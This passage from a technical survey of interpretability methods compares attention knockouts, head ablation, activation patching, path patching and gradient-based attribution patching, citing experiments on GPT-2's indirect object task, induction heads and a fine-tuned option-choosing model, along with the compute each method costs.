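| Input B, component 1 patched from A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input B, component 1 deleted | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The patch makes the score positive, but the deletion leaves it negative. By symmetry, the same is true of component 2. The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. If a component adds −2 on both inputs, patching it does nothing, but deleting it raises the score by 2. Patching therefore misses content that the inputs share, which ablation can detect.

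Real transformers break the second assumption. When an experimenter removes a head, the MLP in the same layer receives a different input, and later components may compensate. Khemais derived an exact expression for the MLP's reaction within one layer and tested the theory on small transformers trained on a recall task. Patching one MLP output flipped 85% of decisions (median restoration score 1.04), while deleting the corresponding directions from the model's weights left 57% of answers correct. The deletion did damage the model, so patching and deletion disagreed less than the theorem allows. Across 39 combinations of deleted components, the simplified model predicted the edited network less well when the reaction it omits was larger (rank correlation −0.83).

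The theorem concerns edits to a model's weights, but the same arithmetic applies to zeroing a value vector if we treat an edge as a component and let $c_i$ be the contribution of its weighted value. A knockout fits the theorem less well because the softmax also increases the head's attention to other positions, so the rest of the network does not stay fixed.

### Several methods on one model

Khan and colleagues ran knockouts, patching, ablations and attention measurements on their option-choosing model. The fine-tuned version followed a misplaced name on 66.9% of 320 questions, and blocking the markers' attention to their own names in layers 14 to 17 cut this to 16.2%. The table compares the methods' results. The model has 28 layers, numbered from zero.

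| Method | Main result |
|---|---|
| Knockout, four layers at a time | Strongest in layers 14–17 and 16–19 |
| Knockout, one layer at a time | Strongest in layer 16, a fall of 41.2 points |
| Restoring the markers' states | Most of the correct option's lead returns from layer 16 |
| Removing one head | A fall of 8.8 points at most |
| Removing all heads in one layer | Falls of at least 5 points in layers 0, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 15 |
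| Attention from markers to their names | Highest in layers 5, 6, 13, 16, 17 and 20 |

Knockouts and patching agree closely. On the questions used to select components, restoring the markers after layer 15 recovered 41% of the correct option's lost lead, and restoring them after layer 16 recovered 90%. On the other questions, recovery rose from 14% to 70%. When a marker is restored after layer 15, attention in layer 16 can still bring in information from the misplaced name, which is no longer possible once layer 16 has run. The jump therefore points to layer 16, as the single-layer knockout did.

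Restoring the markers could not show which tokens their information came from, so the evidence for that part of the account comes from the knockouts. Blocking the edges between names and descriptions in every layer did not reduce the shortcut, which is further evidence against an indirect route through the descriptions.

The descriptions show what patching can miss. Restoring the description tokens recovered at most 5% at any layer, yet blocking the markers' attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised the shortcut from 75.0% to 90.6% on the held-out questions. The descriptions contained the same words in both runs, so their states barely differed and patching them had little effect, even though the model needed them to resist the misplaced names.

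Removing heads gave a much less precise result. The ten heads with the largest effects accounted for only 29% of the summed effect of all heads that favoured the name. Removing those ten lowered the shortcut on the held-out questions from 75.0% to 66.9%, while the knockout in layers 14 to 17 lowered it to 19.4%. Removing 80 heads lowered it to 29.4%, but also cut accuracy with the original names from 90.3% to 41.9%. Accuracy under the knockout was 90.0%. On these questions, cutting one kind of edge across all heads reduced the shortcut more than removing any group of heads tested, and it reduced accuracy far less than removing the largest groups.

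Removing whole layers only partly matches the knockout results, although Khan and colleagues write that it leads to the same region. Of the six layers with falls of at least 5 points, only layer 15 lies in the 14–17 window. The largest fall, to 54.7%, came from removing layer 12, which also lowered accuracy with the original names to 85.0%. Layer 16, the most important in the single-layer knockout, is not among the six. One likely reason is that the markers read both names and descriptions in layer 16. Removing the whole layer would then take away both the misplaced name and the evidence against it, and the effects would partly cancel. Early layers may matter because they prepare representations that the markers read later.

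### Did attention weights predict the results?

Across 13 windows, attention from markers to their own names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking that attention. The windows overlap, so they provide fewer than 13 independent observations. Across 448 heads, attention to the names had a correlation of only 0.01 with the effect of removing the head.

The two correlations involve different interventions, since one uses edge knockouts and the other removes whole heads. A head can matter for reasons unrelated to the blocked edge. For example, the head with the second-largest effect gave 0.0% of its attention to the marker's own name. The head that attended most to that name gave it 74.8% of its attention but was not among the 20 heads with the largest effects. Attention weights narrowed down the layers but didn't show which heads to remove.

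A simple classifier could also identify the name from the marker's state with at least 90% accuracy as early as layer 0. Blocking the name edges anywhere in layers 0 to 7 changed the shortcut by at most 0.6 points. The markers therefore held information about the name long before the reading that drove the decision. The researchers tried to remove the direction that a related classifier used, but this changed the score gap between the competing options even less than removing a random direction did. That test was too weak to show whether the model uses the direction.

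Khan and colleagues wrote down 12 predictions before the experiments, and nine of them failed. They had expected the markers to read the names in the first third of the network, with a few heads doing most of the reading. They had also expected accuracy to fall most when the markers could not attend to the text that the question was about, but blocking those edges in every layer left accuracy at 90.3%. The prediction about patching succeeded. Patched marker states began to restore the decision between layers 10 and 16 and passed 90% by layer 24. No third party time-stamped the predictions, but the nine failures make it unlikely that they were written to fit the results.

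The main knockout result held in five versions of the model. The strongest window was at layers 14–17 in four of them and two layers later in the fifth. All five share one encoder architecture, and a language model wrote and labelled all the questions. The inputs averaged only 101 tokens and covered four sets of options. Information could take different routes in longer texts or in a model that generates its answer token by token.

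### States and parameters

Neither knockouts nor activation patching identifies the parameters that give a model a behaviour. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, point out that a component can look important because it collects or amplifies a signal that earlier components produced. To test the parameters directly, they copy a component's parameters from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model, keep the input fixed, and measure how much this restores an internal signal associated with following instructions.

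Khan and colleagues tried a similar experiment. Copying layers 0 to 13 from the version trained on changed names into the ordinary fine-tuned model lowered shortcut use on the held-out questions from 75.0% to 35.0%. Copying layers 14 to 27 lowered it to 35.6%, and copying everything lowered it to 14.4%.

The earlier half of the network thus changed the behaviour as much as the half that contains the reading window. In a second pair of models, the falls were smaller, from 66.9% to 58.1% and 48.1%. Khan and colleagues caution that the two halves had trained together, so the experiment doesn't show where in the network training made the change. It does show that altering layers before a transfer can weaken a behaviour as much as altering the layers where the transfer happens.

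## How does path patching compare?

Path patching restricts activation patching to the signal that one component sends to another. Wang and colleagues introduced it to work out how GPT-2 small does the indirect object task, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Path patching can isolate connections that no attention knockout can block, because it acts on edges between components rather than edges between token positions.

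### Two meanings of "edge"

An attention edge links two token positions within one head. In path patching, an edge links two components, such as an early head and the query input of a later head. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes such edges as terms in the residual stream, where each earlier component's output is one term in the sum that a later component reads. To alter a single edge, the experimenter changes one term in the input to one later component and leaves that term unchanged for all the others.

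GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. This gives it 32,491 component edges, counting the embedding as a sender, the final output as a receiver, and each head's query, key and value inputs separately. The number of component edges doesn't depend on the length of the text, but the number of attention edges grows roughly with the square of the length. For a text of 15 tokens, the model has 17,280 attention edges.

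Some edges between components don't move information between positions. If two heads in different layers both write at the "to" position, the later head can read the earlier one's output from the residual stream there. No attention mask can block that signal without also blocking something else.

### The procedure

The experimenter needs an original text, a new text, a sender head and one or more receivers. A receiver can be a head's query, key or value input, or the final residual stream. Wang and colleagues use four runs:

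1. Run the new text and store every head's output.
2. Run the original text and store every head's output.
3. Run the original text again, but give the sender its output from the new text. Hold every other head at its output from the original text, and recompute the MLPs and normalisation. Record the query, key or value that the receiver would compute from the resulting stream.
4. Run the original text once more. Replace only the receiver's query, key or value with the recorded one, recompute everything else, and measure the output.

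In the last run, the sender has its normal output again, so only the receiver gets the altered signal. If we ignore normalisation and assume no MLP lies between the two heads, the receiver's query is

$$q' = W_Q\,(x + h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{orig}}),$$

where $x$ is the stream it normally reads and $h$ is the sender's output on each text. If there are MLPs in between, their reactions also reach the receiver. A "direct" path in this method can therefore pass through MLPs, but not through another head.

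### One path in the name task

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first used the final residual stream as the receiver and found the name movers and the negative heads. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries at "to", using new sentences with three unrelated names.

One of these is head 6 in layer 8. In the original sentence, it attends from "to" to the second "John" and writes a signal that steers the name movers away from that name. In a sentence such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to", no name is repeated, so this signal should be missing. The third run records the queries that the name movers would compute without the signal. The fourth run gives them those queries, and the logit difference falls.

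Three other heads had a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues patched all four paths together, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". They traced the signal further back by repeating the search with new receivers.

| Receiver | Senders found |
|---|---|
| Name movers' queries at "to" | Four steering heads in layers 7 and 8 |
| Steering heads' values at the second "John" | Two heads that attend to the first "John" and two that attend to "went" |
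| Keys at "went" in the heads that attend to it | Two heads that attend to the previous token |

A knockout could test parts of this chain. Blocking "to" from attending to the second "John" in layers 7 and 8 would cut off the steering heads, and blocking "to" from attending to "Mary" in layers 9 and 10 would cut off the name movers. But the link between these two groups of heads lies entirely within the residual stream at "to", so there is no attention edge to block.

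### Separating queries, keys and values

A knockout removes a position's key and value from a head's computation together, whereas path patching can change only the queries, keys or values. Wang and colleagues found that other heads affected the steering heads most through the values, and that none had a significant effect through the queries. Two heads that detect the repeated name affected both the keys and the values, but in opposite directions. Patching their whole output would have combined these effects.

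Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Suppose a network has two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the stream. The input $x$ reaches the output by four paths, and the method gives each path its own copy:

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

Putting another text in $x_3$ changes only what the second layer receives from the first. The experimenter can also keep the original text on a few paths and put another text on the rest to test whether those few paths are enough.

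Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to study two induction heads in a small two-layer model without MLPs. Induction heads continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", they help predict "athan", which followed the earlier "N". In the simplest explanation, the query depends only on the current "N", the value only on "athan", and the key on a first-layer head that brings information about the earlier "N" to "athan".

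The table shows how much of the two heads' effect on the model's loss each explanation accounts for. The last column shows the result of restricting all three inputs at once.

| Paths kept | Value | Query | Key | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest explanation | 64% | 49% | 53% | 28% |
| Any first-layer head may also supply the same tokens | 86% | 73% | 56% | 49% |

The key improved least, which suggested that it also depends on earlier tokens. Allowing a match of up to three tokens raised the combined figure to 55%. One head also copied words that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding text matched, and including the paths for this behavior raised the figure to 74%. Knocking out the edge from "N" to "athan" could have shown that the model depends on that edge, but not which of these inputs the simple explanation gets wrong.

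A high score shows that the chosen paths are nearly sufficient, but the model may use others too. For example, if a majority vote of three identical components determines the output, keeping any two gives a perfect score, even though the third normally contributes.

### What freezing gains and loses

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that path patching can distinguish two circuits that look the same under ordinary patching. The table gives an example with invented effects on the output.

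| Circuit | Patch A for all readers | Patch only A's direct path |
|---|---|---|
| A adds 1, and B reacts to A by subtracting 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A acts only through B, which adds 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

If component B compensates for changes to the sender, A, freezing B prevents this and lets path patching measure A's full direct effect. But when A affects the output only through B, freezing B blocks that route and path patching misses the effect. A small path-patching effect therefore doesn't show that the sender is unimportant.

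Freezing also hid the backup heads, which Wang and colleagues found only after they removed the name movers and repeated path patching on the damaged model. One of the negative heads then contributed slightly toward the right name.

Some compensation is still possible with the other heads frozen. MLPs and normalisation can change in the third run, and everything after the receiver can change in the fourth. For example, if altered queries make the name movers copy "John", the outputs of later negative and backup heads can change as a result. When the receiver is the final residual stream, no other head's output can change.

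Freezing is also a poor choice when heads in the same group affect one another. Later name movers depend on earlier ones, so when Wang and colleagues studied what the steering heads write, they patched those heads' whole output and let all later heads respond. They used altered sentences to separate two signals, one for which name was repeated and one for where it first appeared. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99. The name movers therefore rely more on position than on the name.

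Researchers can also freeze only the attention weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) froze them while patching whole states, and 90% of the effect remained, so most of it didn't depend on changes in where heads attend.

Like ordinary patching, path patching can miss what a component does if both prompts contain the information it uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the start of a number range, such as "The organization estimates that 50-". The model continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Patching head 6 in layer 5 from a prompt with a different number left this almost unchanged at 88.0%, but adding noise to the head's input reduced it to 82.5%. The head probably helps the model recognise that the text contains a number, which is true of both prompts.

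Wang and colleagues hold the frozen heads at their values from the original text, but a path's effect could also depend on that choice and differ if the values came from the new text. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this kind of dependence when they patched whole heads.

### Cutting the path to the backup heads

Gupta and colleagues used a path cut to study what backup heads respond to in Pythia models. They removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads, while every other component still received it. Unlike path patching, this method doesn't need a second text.

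After full removal, the backup heads contributed more to the right name on average, but after the cut, their contribution barely changed or fell slightly. If they were reacting to the loss of this direct signal, the cut should have produced the same response as full removal. The negative heads suppressed the right name less after the cut, so they depend at least partly on the direct signal.

The path cut removes the whole direct signal, whereas McDougall and colleagues changed only the part that encodes the right name. Gupta and colleagues suggest that backups respond to changes in the wider computation. Heads or MLPs that normally read the retrieval heads' output may pass on a different signal when that output is missing. The cut doesn't identify these components, and the average could hide backups that react in opposite directions.

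A knockout in a name mover changes the residual stream for every later component, so it can still trigger backup heads through any indirect route. Path patching with the intermediate heads frozen may block that route. The two methods could then give different results for the same name mover, even if both work as intended.

### Estimating effects with gradients

Testing thousands of component edges one by one is slow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, instead estimate the effects of all of them together. If $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are a sender's outputs on two texts and $L$ is the output measure, their estimate for an edge is

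$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e},$$

with the gradient taken in the clean run at the receiver's input. One backward pass supplies the gradients for every receiver. This method, edge attribution patching, assumes that the output changes in a straight line as the signal changes.

That assumption is often poor. On a code documentation completion task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects and were typically about twice as large. Even so, on two of three tasks, ranking edges by these estimates recovered hand-mapped circuits better than ACDC did, an algorithm that tests edges with real patches. The method fails completely if the output measure is the KL divergence from the clean run, because that divergence is at its minimum before any change, so all its gradients are zero.

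*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) averages gradients at several points between the two texts. Five points were enough to find circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour well, although the scores didn't closely match real patching effects.

Saturated attention causes a more specific failure. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that gradients miss important queries and keys when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ changes with its own score at a rate of $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is almost zero at both extremes. Suppose a head has two keys with scores of 8 and 0, and the other text lowers the first score by 12. The first key's weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.018, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.004. *Whose Effect Is It?* estimates that a small weight becomes large only after its score rises by about $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.9 for a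 weight of 0.001.

The corrected method, AtP\*, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. In a test on Pythia-12B, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in finding important attention components. GIM, the method by Edin and colleagues, instead makes the attention weights more even before taking gradients.

AtP\* also addresses direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. If a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.95, its total effect is 0.05. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% shrinks the estimated total to 0.0025. AtP\* disrupts such cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates.

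In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that these fixes are incomplete because most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. They add a second-order term that measures how the gradient changes along the patch. Splitting the patch into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. They also show that correcting for the curvature of an MLP neuron alone produces errors above 750%. This result is weaker evidence against AtP\*, which recalculates the softmax exactly and doesn't use that correction.

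The idea behind AtP\* could also provide a cheap estimate of knockouts. A gradient with respect to the score is no use here, because a knockout changes the score by minus infinity, but the resulting change in the weights is finite. If the blocked key has weight $w$ and $g_k$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the weight on key $k$, the estimated effect is

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{w}{1-w}\,(\bar{g} - g_j), \qquad \bar{g} = \sum_k \alpha_k g_k,$$

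where $j$ is the blocked key. One forward and one backward pass would cover every attention edge. The estimate treats the later computation as linear, so it could badly misjudge compensation and the joint effect of blocking several layers.

### What does each method cost?

The table compares the computation needed for one prompt, or one pair of prompts, in GPT-2 small. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much as a forward pass.

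| Experiment | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one window centred on each layer | 13 | 0 |
| Activation patching of every head | 146 | 0 |
| Path patching from every head to one set of receivers | Up to 290 | 0 |
| Exact patching of every component edge | About 32,500 | 0 |
| Edge attribution patching of every component edge | 2 | 1 |
| AtP\* for every head input and output | Fewer than 4 | 13 |

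The gap is much larger for individual neurons. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, each of which would need its own forward pass. They recommend ranking components with gradients and then testing the top ones with real patches. The patches reveal which components the ranking overestimated, but not which ones it missed. The researchers therefore also patch random groups of components to estimate how large any missed effect could be.

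Gradient methods can also work without a second text. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) look for directions that gradients share across paraphrases of the same prompt. Their method matched or outperformed edge attribution patching and its variants on 12 tasks. However, it ranks components by their parameters and does not show which component sends a signal to which.

### The four methods side by side

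| | Attention knockout | Head ablation | Activation patching | Path patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What changes** | Attention between chosen positions | A head's whole output | An internal state, copied from another run | One component's signal to another |
| **What stays fixed** | The text and the rest of the mask | The text and everything computed before the head | The text and everything computed before the state | The text and, up to the receiver, all other heads |
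| **Question** | Does the output depend on this transfer between positions? | Does the output depend on this head? | Does this state carry the difference between the two texts? | Does the sender affect the output through this receiver? |
| **Exposure to compensation** | Later components can respond, but blocked heads can't use the blocked edges | All later components can respond | All later components can respond | Heads between sender and receiver can't respond; MLPs and anything after the receiver can |
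| **Second input** | Not needed | Not needed for zero ablation; other versions use other inputs | Needed, or a noisy version of the first | Needed, unless the experimenter cuts the path |
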